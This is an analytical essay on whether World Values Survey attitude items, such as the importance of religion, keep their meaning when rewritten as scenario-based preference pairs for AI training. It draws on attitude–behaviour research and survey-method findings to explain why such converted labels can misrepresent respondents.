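# Turning Abstract Survey Items into Scenario Preferences for AI Training: Does the Meaning Survive?

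## From an agree/disagree item to a training preference

For decades, social scientists have measured what people value by asking large samples how far they agree with general statements, or how important they find things like family, work and religion. People who build AI language models also need information about values, because they train models to prefer some answers to others. But survey data records each person's position on a scale, whereas a model learns from requests with two possible answers, one better than the other. Several research projects now convert survey data by rewriting a question and a person's answer to it as a concrete situation with a preferred course of action. A language model usually does the rewriting, and the respondent may not recognise the result as their own view.

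### Attitude items

An attitude item is a survey question about how far a person agrees with a general statement, or how important they find something. The best-known collection belongs to the World Values Survey, which academics have run in waves since 1981. In the seventh wave, interviewers ask respondents how important family, friends, leisure time, politics, work and religion each are in their life. Answers to the religion item, Q6, are coded 1 for "very important", 2 for "rather important", 3 for "not very important" and 4 for "not at all important", so a lower number means religion is more important to the respondent.

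Other items use different scales. "When a mother works for pay, the children suffer" has four codes, from strong agreement to strong disagreement, with no midpoint. "Work is a duty towards society" has five, with "neither agree nor disagree" in the middle. Some questions run from 1 to 10. "Don't know" is coded −1 and a refusal −2, and interviewers may record these answers but not offer them. They must also read every question exactly as written, without rephrasing or clarifying anything, so that researchers can compare an answer from Morocco with one from Germany.

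The codes only give an order. A respondent with code 1 finds religion more important than a respondent with code 2 does, but we can't tell from them how much more, or whether the step from 1 to 2 is as big as the step from 3 to 4.

Answers to Q6 differ widely between countries. In the United States file of the World Values Survey (2024), 859 of 2,596 respondents (33.1%) chose "very important", 616 "rather important", 589 "not very important" and 516 "not at all important", while 16 gave no answer. In the Moroccan file of the World Values Survey (2024), 1,068 of 1,200 respondents (89%) chose "very important". In the German file of the World Values Survey (2023), 212 of 1,528 (13.9%) did. These figures are unweighted, so they are not estimates for whole populations.

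### Preference pairs

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one preferred and one rejected. Typically, a model produces both answers and a human annotator picks the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to train on such pairs. In the older way, developers first fit a reward model that tends to score preferred answers above rejected ones, then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

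Both methods, as the paper sets them out, rest on the Bradley–Terry model, an old formula that turns a gap between two scores into a probability of choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. If A's score is 1 higher, its chance of winning is about 73%, and if it is 2 higher, about 88%.

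DPO remains a standard tool. *Jais 2* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a DPO stage with more than 200,000 pairs, in which a language model acted as judge and supplied preferred responses. Preference pairs therefore need not come from human choices, and converted survey data depart less from normal practice than they might seem to.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects, however, that pairwise comparisons record neither the strength of a preference nor the reason for it. They also don't let an annotator separate personal taste from a view about the public good. That distinction will matter when the religion item becomes a question about company policy.

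### Why builders convert

The people who produce preference data come from very few places. HH, Anthropic's 2022 dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers, had 115 annotators and comparisons only in English, according to Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited much more widely, reaching 1,500 people born in 75 countries. But they included census-matched samples from the United Kingdom and the United States, which together supply over 40% of participants, and they acknowledge that their sample skews White, Western and educated and contains only English speakers. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes a study with careful demographic sampling, but so far only in those two countries.

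The joint file of the European and World Values surveys for 2017 to 2022 covers more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries or regions, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. The eighth wave of the World Values Survey should finish by the end of 2028, according to Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Tracking the Pulse of the People*.

One alternative to converting surveys is to pay for preference data in more countries. Zhang and colleagues did this, and their dataset is the best of its kind for this purpose, with 3,603 annotators and two thirds of its comparisons in languages other than English. But it cost 28 to 90 dollars per annotator-hour and covered only five countries. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), who present the converted dataset *PLURAL*, argue that no feasible annotation effort could match the scale and rigour of the surveys. They call this the problem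 of reach. There is also a problem of usability, because DPO can't train directly on a column of codes from 1 to 4. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) describes the same mismatch between the World Values Survey, which has 290 items with response scales, and preference training, which needs a query, some answers and a ranking.

Another argument for conversion is that it lets annotators choose between answers that express different values. Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four answers to everyday requests with 21 models, and in 60 to 80% of cases the set had no answer that leaned towards traditional values, or none that leaned towards economic and physical security. A bereaved user who would like a reply that speaks to their faith, for example, cannot express that preference if all four replies are secular. Writing one answer for each side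 of a survey item avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues also got much more varied sets without conversion, just by prompting a model for four responses with diverse values.

### From religion to company holidays

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, turn Q6, "How important is religion in your life?", into a decision at work: "Your company is considering replacing religious holidays with elective holidays." The person must support the new policy (option A) or oppose it (option B). Dang and colleagues include the religion item only as an illustration, and they use such scenarios to measure and steer models rather than to build preference pairs, but turning this one into a preference pair would take little more work. A builder of training data would write the situation as a user's request for advice, write one answer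 in favour of the policy and one against, and mark one as preferred based on the respondent's code. The natural rule is that codes 1 and 2 mean "oppose" and codes 3 and 4 mean "support".

Quite a lot has come in that was not in the item.

The scenario adds a workplace setting, whereas Q6 is about a person's whole life. Religion may fill someone's Sundays and evenings without affecting their job.

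The respondent described their own life, but the person in the scenario takes a position on a rule that also binds their colleagues. Someone can pray every day and still think an employer's calendar should have nothing to do with religion.

Competing interests may well decide which option a person chooses. Elective holidays are flexible and arguably fairer to colleagues of other faiths, while fixed holidays give families and friends the same days off. A person who dislikes changes at work also has a reason to choose option B, which keeps the status quo, whatever they think of God.

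The scenario also offers only two options. In the survey, sixteen Americans gave no answer to Q6, and many other items offer a middle position. With a five-point item, the builder has to drop everyone who chose "neither agree nor disagree" or assign them to one side.

The conversion also loses the degrees in the original answers, even when a builder adds no story. *VISTA* (2026), a method for steering models with a few of a user's survey answers, rewrites each item as two first-person statements, one per side, with no workplace or colleagues, but it still cuts four-point opinion scales at the midpoint. Cutting Q6 there puts 1,475 of the American respondents on the religious side and 1,105 on the other. The split is 1,183 to 17 in Morocco and 588 to 934 in Germany. But the makeup of the religious side differs by country. About 90% of the Moroccans on it answered "very important", against 58%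 of the Americans and 36% of the Germans.

Training on many respondents doesn't bring the degrees back. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if every respondent in a country contributes one vote on the same pair, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of votes, which is about 0.29 for the United States and 4.2 for Morocco. The gap depends on how many people fall on each side, not on how strongly they feel. If all 1,068 Moroccans who said "very important" had said "rather important" instead, the gap would still be 4.2.

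### Three questions about validity

Psychologists who build tests distinguish a construct, the underlying attitude or value, from an indicator, the question they use to measure it. A conversion swaps one indicator for another. The swap can be valid in at least three senses, and a dataset can do well in one and badly in another.

1. Content validity: do the scenario and its options concern the construct that the item measures?
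2. Respondent-level validity: would the person who gave the survey answer choose the option that the builder marked as preferred?
3. Transfer: does a model that has trained on one form of question behave accordingly when someone tests it in another?

The holiday scenario does reasonably well on content. It is about the place of religion in shared life, its two options represent opposing positions on that subject, and a panel of sensible readers would probably approve it. One could object that Q6 is about private importance while the scenario is about public arrangements, but we can grant for the sake of argument that it passes.

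Suppose three employees work for a German company that closes for Christmas and Easter. A devout Catholic answered "very important" and opposes the new policy, so the rule labels her correctly. A devout Muslim also answered "very important", but he supports the policy because he would happily work on Easter Monday in exchange for a day off at Eid. The rule labels him as opposed. An atheist answered "not at all important", but she opposes the policy because she likes having the whole family at home at Christmas. The rule labels her as a supporter. Two of the three labels are wrong even though all three employees understood the item, answered it honestly and would see that the scenario is about religion.

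Reversing the rule would correct the second and third labels but make the first wrong. Knowing each person's denomination would help with the Muslim employee, but not with the atheist, whose reason has nothing to do with religion. Members of religious minorities are among the people whose views builders hoped to include by using surveys, but a rule that equates "religious" with "attached to the official holidays" will label many of them backwards.

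The three employees are invented, and how often real respondents depart from their labels is an empirical question. There is some reason to expect a gap between labels and choices. Kirk and colleagues had participants rate the importance of qualities such as factuality in a chatbot's answers, and later rate how much the same qualities mattered when they chose an answer in an actual conversation. The two sets of ratings were weakly correlated. They suggest that features of the conversations, the models or the task may explain this, so the result doesn't prove that people ignore their stated priorities. Still, participants rated the same qualities both times, without a change of subject as large as the one from faith to holidays.

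Annotators' choices are also an imperfect standard. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often produce a judgment on the spot, or without holding any real opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A respondent who faced the holiday scenario twice might answer differently the second time, so it would be unfair to expect a converted label to match that person's choice every time.

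Transfer concerns what the model learns, and the answer can differ from the answers to the other two questions. Suppose a developer trains a model on many holiday pairs in which "oppose" is the preferred answer, then tests it by asking for advice about a prayer room or a religious school. The model may have learned to take religion seriously, to defend traditional arrangements, or just to advise against changes in company policy. The training pairs fit all three lessons equally well. Good transfer also wouldn't correct the Muslim employee's wrong label. If the model learned from that label to protect the Christian calendar, and did so reliably in new situations, it would pass a test of transfer while giving advice he disagrees with each time.

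## Why a general attitude may not settle a particular choice

Psychologists have studied real people like the three employees in the holiday example since the 1930s. In the most famous study, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple and recorded whether restaurants and hotels would serve them. Virtually all of them did. LaPiere then wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, and almost all the replies were refusals. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) describes this study and later ones that also found a weak link between attitudes and behaviour. In 1937 Corey let college students score their own tests and found virtually no relation between what they thought of cheating and whether they cheated. By 1969 Allan Wicker had reviewed dozens of such studies and found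 that correlations between attitudes and behaviour rarely rose above .30, so differences in attitude usually accounted for no more than about 9% of the differences in behaviour.

Wicker more or less recommended abandoning the idea of attitudes. Most psychologists kept it and looked for reasons why attitudes had predicted behavior so badly. Several of those reasons also apply to converted survey items, though perhaps less strongly. Choosing an option in a written scenario requires no sacrifice or commitment, so responses to an item and a scenario could well agree more closely than attitudes and actions do.

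### Matching the question to the act

One explanation is that researchers asked about one thing and observed another. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, described any act by its target, action, context and time. For example, someone might enrol (action) in a continuing education course (target) at the local community college (context) the next time the college offers it (time). Their compatibility principle holds that an attitude predicts an act well when the attitude question and the act match on these elements, at the same level of generality. In the studies they reviewed, attitudes and acts were strongly related only where at least the target and the action matched.

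The holiday scenario is a poor match for Q6 by that standard. Q6 specifies only a target (religion in the respondent's life), while the scenario adds an action, a context and a time.

The classic demonstration concerns contraception. Davidson and Jaccard (1979), in *Variables that moderate the attitude-behavior relation*, followed 244 married women in a Midwestern urban area for two years and recorded, among other things, whether they used the contraceptive pill. The women had given their attitudes at four levels of specificity, which correlated with use of the pill as follows:

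| Attitude towards | Correlation with pill use |
|---|---|
| Birth control | .08 |
| Birth control pills | .32 |
| Using birth control pills | .53 |
| Using birth control pills during the next two years | .57 |

The broadest question predicted pill use poorly because a woman who approves of birth control may use a diaphragm or be trying for a baby. Naming the product and then the action accounted for almost all of the rise in correlation, and specifying the time period added only .04. Even the attitude that best predicted pill use left about two thirds of the variation unexplained. Some of that variation was due to things outside the women's control, and some to women changing their minds, since attitudes predicted behaviour less well after two years than after one.

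Kraus's 1995 meta-analysis of 88 studies also found that attitudes correlated more strongly with later behaviour when the two measures were equally specific. The average correlation was .38. Ajzen and colleagues give his figures for eight studies that varied only how closely the measures matched: .54 for attitudes towards the act itself and .13 for general attitudes. This evidence is fairly old, though, and a recent review, *Progress on theory of planned behavior research*, lists the match between measures as a factor that meta-analyses of health behaviour have yet to test.

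The most relevant result for conversion may come from *Population psychology*, an earlier and less famous survey of 270 married women about family planning. It used a questionnaire to measure both the women's attitudes and what they intended to do. The correlation between the two fell as the attitude question became more or less specific than the intention question. A difference in specificity can therefore weaken the link between two survey answers, in addition to any gap between what people say and what they do.

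A builder could convert only items that are already specific. "When a mother works for pay, the children suffer" matches a mother's request for advice about a job offer more closely than Q6 matches a holiday calendar. But following the compatibility principle fully would mean asking respondents about each scenario directly, which would make the survey unnecessary.

### Easy choices and hard ones

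The psychologist Donald Campbell offered a different explanation for LaPiere's hotels in 1963. He argued that refusing guests by letter is easy, whereas turning away a polite couple at the front desk is hard. A strongly prejudiced owner would do both, and an unprejudiced owner would do neither. A moderately prejudiced owner would refuse by letter but give the couple a room when they arrived. This would not be inconsistent, because it takes more prejudice to turn people away in person than by letter.

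Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, express this idea with the Rasch model, which comes from the theory of testing. A pupil's chance of solving a problem depends on the pupil's ability and the problem's difficulty, and in the same way a person's chance of doing something depends on how strong their attitude is and how much the act costs in money, effort or disapproval. A slightly more general version of the model is:

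P(choose A) = logistic(a(θ − b)) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Here A is the option that expresses the attitude, θ (theta) is the strength of the person's attitude, and b is the difficulty of choosing A in this scenario, measured on the same scale as θ. The number a is how sharply choices depend on the attitude. If a is 0, the scenario has nothing to do with the attitude and everyone has a 50% chance of choosing A. In the Rasch model, every scenario has the same a. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a(θ − b) in place of the gap between two scores.

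Suppose a respondent agrees that religion is important to them, with a = 1 and θ = 1. In an easy scenario, they have plenty of leave and must decide whether to take a day off for a religious festival. If b = −1, the chance that they take the day is logistic(2), or 88%. In a hard scenario, they must decide whether to refuse a promotion because it would mean working every Sunday. If b = 2, the chance that they refuse is logistic(−1), or 27%. Both scenarios are about religion and work, but the best guess for the same person is A in the first and B in the second, so the same "agree" supports opposite labels.

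The problem also affects people who disagree. Suppose that a second respondent has θ = −1 and says that religion is not important, and that the builder marks A as preferred for the first respondent and B for the second.

| Difficulty of A | First person chooses A | Second person chooses A | Average accuracy of the two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = −1 | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| b = 0 | 73% | 27% | 73% |
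| b = 2 | 27% | 5% | 61% |

In the hard scenario, the label for the less religious person is right 95% of the time and the label for the more religious person is usually wrong. A builder who checked only the average accuracy, 61%, would miss this difference.

Cutting a scale at its midpoint therefore means guessing how difficult the scenario is, because it assumes that the scenario's threshold lies between "rather important" and "not very important". Sometimes that is about right. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, describe a study in which Americans rated congressional candidates from 1 to 9 and later reported their votes. The chance of voting for a candidate changed little between ratings of 1 and 4, rose steeply between 4 and 6, and changed little again after that, so a midpoint cut would lose very little. But Tormala and Rucker suggest that buying a new car may follow a different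 curve, flat until the attitude is extremely favourable and then steep. The curve for refusing a promotion for the sake of Sunday worship is surely more like the one for buying a car.

Kaiser and two co-authors applied Campbell's idea to 50 environmental behaviours, ordered by difficulty. Ajzen and colleagues call the results encouraging, but they also describe an experiment that counts against the idea. People had the chance to contribute to a scholarship fund, once hypothetically and once with real money. Campbell's account implies that those who agreed only in the hypothetical case should have had lukewarm attitudes, but their attitudes towards contributing were no less favourable than those of the people who agreed both times. So thresholds can't fully explain why people's actions differ from what they say. Converting survey items into scenarios raises the more modest question of whether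 some scenarios require a stronger attitude than others, which seems hard to deny.

A more serious difficulty is that this form of the model gives each scenario one value of b for everybody. Kaiser and Wilson say that researchers have to check this assumption in each setting. It looks false in the holiday scenario, where the Muslim employee would lose a day off at Eid by opposing the new policy and the Catholic employee would lose nothing.

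### Ratings without prices

The threshold model treats anything that keeps a person from acting on an attitude as a difficulty, but the obstacle is often something else the person values.

Respondents to the World Values Survey rate the importance of religion and work separately, so they can call both "very important" without having to choose between them. Suppose Maria and Jonas give identical answers to every question in the survey, and each is offered a job with Sunday shifts, which would mean missing church. Maria would miss a service for an extra 30 euros, but Jonas would want 300. If the shift pays an extra 100 euros, Maria takes the job and Jonas turns it down. They would both turn it down at 20 euros and both take it at 400.

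The survey doesn't record these exchange rates, and a finer scale wouldn't either. Maria and Jonas could both rate religion at 9.2 out of 10 and work at 8.7 and still want different sums, because neither rating refers to an amount of anything. The scenario's writer has to add one. If a language model writes "slightly better pay" in one version and "a life-changing salary" in another, the wording may well determine which option most respondents choose, even though the subject is the same.

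Trade-offs are a major part of the leading theory of values, developed by the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He distinguishes ten basic values, such as tradition, security, achievement and benevolence, and arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values tend to go together, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. In *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), he argues that the relative importance of several values guides action. For example, going to church may serve tradition and conformity but conflict with hedonism and stimulation. For this reason, and because people use rating scales differently, Schwartz recommends subtracting each person's average rating from their rating of each value. The adjusted ratings show which values a person ranks above others, but they can't distinguish Maria from Jonas, whose rankings are the same.

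Voting shows how much it helps to know people's attitudes towards both options in a choice. Tormala and Rucker point out that a vote depends on what people think of the rival candidates as well as their own. Kaiser and Wilson reanalysed data from the 1984 American presidential election, in which respondents judged Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale on 22 items each. Attitudes towards the two men were only moderately opposed, with a correlation of −.44, so plenty of people liked both or neither. Using both attitudes, Kaiser and Wilson classified 88% of reported votes correctly, compared with the 58% they would have got right by guessing "Reagan" for everyone.

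This is partly good news for conversion, because the items were general judgments and the vote was a single act. But the survey asked about both options on the ballot, while a converted Q6 covers only the respondent's view of religion. A single combined score, running from pro-Reagan to pro-Mondale, did almost as well (87%), but it also drew on judgments of both men.

Some survey items contain a trade-off. The World Values Survey asks people whether they would choose freedom or equality if they had to, and in another question, freedom or security. It also asks whether protecting the environment should have priority even if it means slower growth and some loss of jobs. These items should convert into scenarios better than a rating of a single value, although a scenario writer could interpret "some loss of jobs" in many ways.

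### Distant ideals and local pictures

Even if a scenario had the right difficulty and trade-offs, people might think about it differently from the survey item. According to construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed, people picture distant events abstractly, by their central features, and near events with their practical details. An event can be distant in time or place, but also because it involves people one isn't close to or because it is unlikely. Ajzen and colleagues cite a study of lotteries in which people gave more weight to how desirable entering was, as opposed to how practical, when the chance of winning was small.

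*When Values Matter* (Eyal, Sagristano and colleagues, 2009) applied the theory to values and found that people's values predicted what they intended to do in the distant future better than what they intended to do soon. If that is right, Q6 and the holiday scenario are badly matched for a reason that has little to do with their subject. Q6 asks how important religion is in your life, which is a very abstract question. The scenario describes a policy that your own company is considering this month, which brings to mind practical details such as school terms, train tickets and who will cover the phones.

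It would be unwise to rely too heavily on the claim about values and intentions, because an attempt to replicate a different but similar finding from the same line of research failed. The earlier finding was that people judge moral offences more harshly when they imagine them further away in time. Žeželj and Jokić tried to replicate it in 2014 and found no systematic effect of distance in time.

Value instantiations are the particular acts people have in mind when they think of a value. Hanel, Maio and colleagues studied them among students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (2018). They first asked 630 students for situations and behaviours that exemplified various values. The typical examples differed between the countries in several ways, and examples also varied a great deal within each country. In a second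 study, 677 students were able to match examples to values, even when the examples came only from another country. The students seemed to share an understanding of what the values meant even though they pictured different examples.

A scenario may pass a panel of readers' check on content and still not match what a respondent had in mind when answering the survey. A reader in Mumbai may correctly recognise that a scenario from London is about family security, yet have thought of nothing like it when answering. Unfamiliar examples also seem to influence people less than familiar ones. In earlier experiments by Maio and colleagues, people who had thought about a typical case of equality later treated others more equally than people who had thought about an unusual one.

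### The case for converting anyway

The best reason to still expect conversion to work is that values are supposed to guide conduct across situations. Schwartz makes this part of the definition of values, saying that they differ from norms and attitudes because they go beyond particular actions and settings. If a person's honesty had no bearing on how they behaved at work, with friends or with strangers, it would be odd to call it one of their values.

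There is also evidence that general attitudes predict conduct well when many acts are added together. In 1974 Fishbein and Ajzen measured people's attitudes towards religion and asked which of 100 religious behaviours they performed, from praying before meals to giving money to religious institutions. The attitudes were mostly poor predictors of any single behaviour, but Ajzen and colleagues report correlations of .61 to .71 with the total. One devout person may give money while another gives time, because each act also depends on other things, such as income and free evenings, which largely cancel out in the sum.

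*Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure*, by Weigel and Newman, describes a field experiment that did not rely on self-reported behavior. Over eight months, 44 residents of a medium-sized town had various opportunities to help the environment. Their attitudes correlated .29 on average with single acts and .62 with an index that combined those acts. The sample is small, but the pattern is the same as for religion.

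I don't think the analogy quite holds for converted datasets, although their builders can write hundreds of scenarios for each value and might hope for the same benefit.

Fishbein and Ajzen added up people's actions, but a converted dataset contains no choices by the respondent, only labels that a rule derived from one answer. A hundred scenarios labelled from the same "very important" repeat that answer a hundred times, so the labels have no independent errors that would cancel when added up.

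Suppose that, in the threshold model, half the scenarios are as easy as the festival (b = −1) and half are as hard as the promotion (b = 2). The respondent with θ = 1 would choose the religious option in about 58% of them, but the dataset labels it as their choice in every one. A model trained on these labels would learn the preferences of someone much more devout than the respondent. Adding more people doesn't help, because in a country where everyone had θ = 1, the majority would still take the promotion.

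Varying the scenarios may help more with what the model being trained learns. If the scenarios cover workplaces, schools, weddings and hospitals, and the religious option sometimes requires little sacrifice and sometimes a lot, then religion is the main thing the preferred answers share, and the model has a better chance of learning it. But the scenarios have to vary in the right ways. If the language model that writes them always sets religion against convenience, or always makes the employer Christian, a thousand scenarios will have the same slant as ten. How to average over scenarios, and how many a builder needs, are questions of test design.

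Some values probably survive conversion into scenario preferences better than others. In *Values and Behavior* (2003), Bardi and Schwartz found that tradition and stimulation were strongly related to the behaviours that express them, while security, conformity, achievement and benevolence were only marginally related to theirs. They suggest that social pressure may explain the difference. Most people help a friend whether or not benevolence matters much to them, so helping reveals little about their values.

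### What each theory predicts for a converted dataset

These theories predict that the wrong labels will occur in different places, so a builder could distinguish between the theories by giving some respondents both the items and the scenarios.

If the compatibility principle is the main explanation, the labels should improve as the item gets closer to the scenario. An item that names an action should produce better labels than one that names only a subject, and a scenario about prayer at home should fit Q6 better than one about company policy. If the contraception findings apply here, matching the time frame should matter much less.

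If Campbell is right, hard scenarios should produce wrong labels mostly for people who endorsed the value, and easy scenarios mostly for people who didn't. Anyone who makes the hard choice should nearly always make the easy one too. A midpoint cut discards the difference between "very important" and "rather important", which should be most useful in the hard scenarios.

Trade-offs should produce a less consistent pattern, because two people can rank the same scenarios differently. Someone who cares about money but not about colleagues' opinions will find the promotion hard to refuse and the prayer break easy to ask for, while someone with the opposite priorities may find the reverse. Adding the respondent's answers about the competing value should then improve the labels, as should stating what the person would have to give up. Increasing that sacrifice should change people's choices even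 when the rest of the wording stays the same.

Construal level theory predicts that labels will fit better when the scenario is remote, such as a policy that takes effect in three years, and worse when it is imminent and full of practical detail. This would be a problem for builders, since users mostly ask chatbots for advice about things they have to do soon.

If people in different countries picture the same value through different acts, the accuracy of the labels should vary by country, even after controlling for how important the value is in each. Locally written scenarios should also do better than imported ones. Readers in every country might still agree on which value each scenario was about.

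## Survey evidence on principles, applications and question context

Some surveys have asked people whether they accept a principle and whether they accept something that follows from it. This is close to converting a survey item into a scenario preference, except that respondents answer the second question themselves instead of having a rule infer their answer from the first. We can therefore work out how often such a rule would have been wrong. In other experiments, researchers kept the subject the same and varied the response format, the order of the questions or the amount of detail. Their results are a rough guide to how far a scenario writer can unintentionally shift people's answers.

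### Democracy in general and in Tallahassee

Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, interviewed registered voters in two university towns: Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. They drew one per cent of the names on each town's register at random. The voters had to agree or disagree with general statements such as "Public officials should be chosen by majority vote" and "The minority should be free to criticize majority decisions". Agreement with these principles ranged from 94.7% to 98.0%.

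The same voters then considered ten applications. For example, the principle that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy implies that people who pay no tax should have a vote in a referendum on a tax-funded project. For each of the ten, fewer than 90% of voters in each town gave the answer that the principle seems to require. On six, opinion in both towns was closer to an even split than to unanimity. A majority gave the undemocratic answer on four applications in Ann Arbor and six in Tallahassee. Most voters in both towns would have kept a legally elected Communist from becoming mayor.

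Prothro and Grigg give percentages for each statement but don't say how individuals combined their answers. We can still calculate the minimum share of voters who held two given views. In Tallahassee, 42% said that a black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. If 95% of the same voters accepted that people in a minority should be free to seek majority support, at least 37% held both views (95 + 42 − 100). A dataset builder who labelled everyone in the 95% as a defender of the black candidate's right to run would then be wrong about at least 37 of every 95 people, or 39%.

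The share of wrong labels would be much higher for the taxpayers' referendum. Among Tallahassee's highly educated voters, 81.5% gave the undemocratic answer, so on the same assumption at least 80% of the labels would be wrong. Yet this conversion has very high content validity. Prothro and Grigg present it as a syllogism: every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, people who pay no tax are citizens, so they should have a vote.

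The wording of the questions probably exaggerates the drop. Agreeing was the democratic answer to all the general statements, but disagreeing was the democratic answer to six of the ten applications. Anyone who tends to agree with statements read by an interviewer would therefore look democratic on the general statements but undemocratic on those six applications. This can't be the whole explanation, though. Voters were also divided on the statements about a speech against religion, a speech in favour of Communism and a medical association that gets doctors to vote as a bloc, where agreeing was the democratic answer.

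Answers about an application can also differ from conduct. A few months before the survey, a black candidate had campaigned for mayor in Tallahassee, and white residents did not try to stop the campaign. As in LaPiere's study, people behaved more tolerantly than their later answers suggested. A respondent's answer to a concrete question is better evidence of their view than a label a rule assigns, but it isn't conclusive.

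### Racial equality and the policies that promote it

The best-known gap of this kind concerns race. Schuman, Steeh and Bobo (1985), in *Racial Attitudes in America*, compiled decades of national surveys of white Americans. By 1972, about 97% said black people should have as good a chance as white people to get any kind of job. But in surveys from the 1960s and 1970s, fewer than 40% said the federal government should see to it that black people got fair treatment in jobs. Sociologists call this the principle–policy gap.

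Rajasekar, Stewart and Hartmann (2024), in *Principle-Policy and Principle-Personal Gaps in Americans' Diversity Attitudes*, found a similar gap in an early 2014 national survey of 2,521 people. They built one scale from five questions about principles, such as how important it is that "we value racial diversity", and another from five questions about policies such as affirmative action. Both scales run from 0 to 15, and the average score was 12.06 for principle and 5.25 for policy.

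The gap of nearly seven points between principle and policy may well be real, but its size depends heavily on how the researchers scored the answers, so it should not be read as a measure of hypocrisy. Someone with no opinion about affirmative action scores 0 on that question, the same as an opponent. A third scale, which asks how respondents would feel if their child married, for example, a Muslim, an atheist or an immigrant, has a similar problem. "Approve" scores 3 for each group, while "no difference" scores only 1, although many people would consider it the more tolerant answer. A respondent who said "no difference" about all five groups would score 5, which is the median.

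### Three readings of the gap

People may accept a principle and reject its application because they were insincere about the principle. Few Americans now want to tell an interviewer that they oppose racial equality, and Rajasekar and colleagues note that praise for diversity goes along with social norms against bigotry. Insincerity probably explains some of the gap between support for principles and support for their applications. But they also found substantial gaps among Americans of different races and at both ends of the political spectrum, which counts against the idea that the gap is mainly hidden prejudice among white or conservative people.

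Prothro and Grigg's preferred explanation was that respondents did not know what the principles imply. Highly educated voters gave more democratic answers than less educated voters to all ten applications, and this difference remained after controlling for town and income. Highly educated voters were also the most opposed to restricting the vote to well-informed people, although such a rule would have affected them least. If this explanation is right, one could defend the converted label as the answer the respondent would give after some thought.

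That defence doesn't work for the taxpayers' referendum. Three quarters of Ann Arbor's highly educated voters also gave the undemocratic answer, and it is hard to believe that they couldn't follow a three-line syllogism. More likely, they thought that people who pay for something should decide whether to buy it. This is a second principle, which the general statement about equal influence gave them no reason to mention. Prothro and Grigg suspected that voters who would silence a Communist were expressing a view of Communists and not of free speech.

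The policy questions about race also involve other principles of this kind. A person can want employers to treat black applicants fairly without wanting the federal government to supervise those employers. One policy question in the 2014 survey names a competing principle by asking whether "preferential treatment for racial minorities violates the principle of equal opportunity".

The second-principle reading seems to explain the most, although scholars still dispute what the Tallahassee and Ann Arbor answers show. Femia (1979), in *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, set out to cast doubt on both the theory and the evidence. Prothro and Grigg call it inconsistent to accept an "unqualified" premise and reject what follows from it. But people who agree with a one-line statement in an interview are usually saying what they would favour if nothing else were at stake, rather than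 promising to apply it without exception. That is a fair way to answer the question, but it makes their answers a poor basis for labelling a scenario in which something else is at stake.

Scenario writers therefore have to choose the actor carefully. When a writer turns "religion is important in my life" into a decision about company policy, respondents' attitudes to employers affect their answers, just as attitudes to the federal government affected answers to the question about jobs. An unfamiliar or neutral actor distorts answers less than one people already feel strongly about.

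Where a question is asked can matter as much as the actor it describes. Voters in Ann Arbor and Tallahassee accepted the same principles at almost the same rates. But when asked whether a black candidate could run for mayor, more than 90% of highly educated voters in Ann Arbor gave the democratic answer, while Tallahassee's voters as a whole split almost evenly. A builder who checked the labels only in Ann Arbor would have missed this difference.

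### Agreeing out of habit

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) reports that more than a hundred studies have found it, and describes three explanations, each with some support. Some people agree out of politeness. Others defer to a researcher who seems to have higher status and to believe the statement. Others are saving effort, because it is easier to think of reasons why a statement might be true than to look for reasons why it is false.

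Item-specific questions avoid the problem by offering answer options that describe the subject itself. For example, a researcher can ask whether someone's health is excellent, very good, good, fair or bad, instead of asking how far they agree that it is excellent.

Saris and colleagues compared the two formats in the European Social Survey. Respondents answered questions on the same topic in two formats, about an hour apart, and chance decided which alternative version they received. From the correlations between the answers, Saris and colleagues estimated the quality of each question, meaning the share of the variation in answers that reflects people's opinions. The rest comes from random error or from the way people use a particular format. These are the average results for three of the questions:

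| Topic | Countries | Item-specific | Agree/disagree, five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether family doctors treat patients as equals | 14 | .76 | .40 ("usually") or .18 ("rarely") |
| Admitting immigrants of a different ethnic group | 23 | .89 | .51 |
| Effect of immigration on cultural life | 23 | .81 | .45 |

Adding more answer options made agree/disagree questions worse. With eleven options, the quality of the question about cultural life fell from .45 to .28.

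There were exceptions. Item-specific questions did worse in Belgium in one experiment, and they did badly everywhere when respondents had to say how often doctors keep the whole truth from patients, presumably because most people don't know. Earlier comparisons of the two formats had mixed results.

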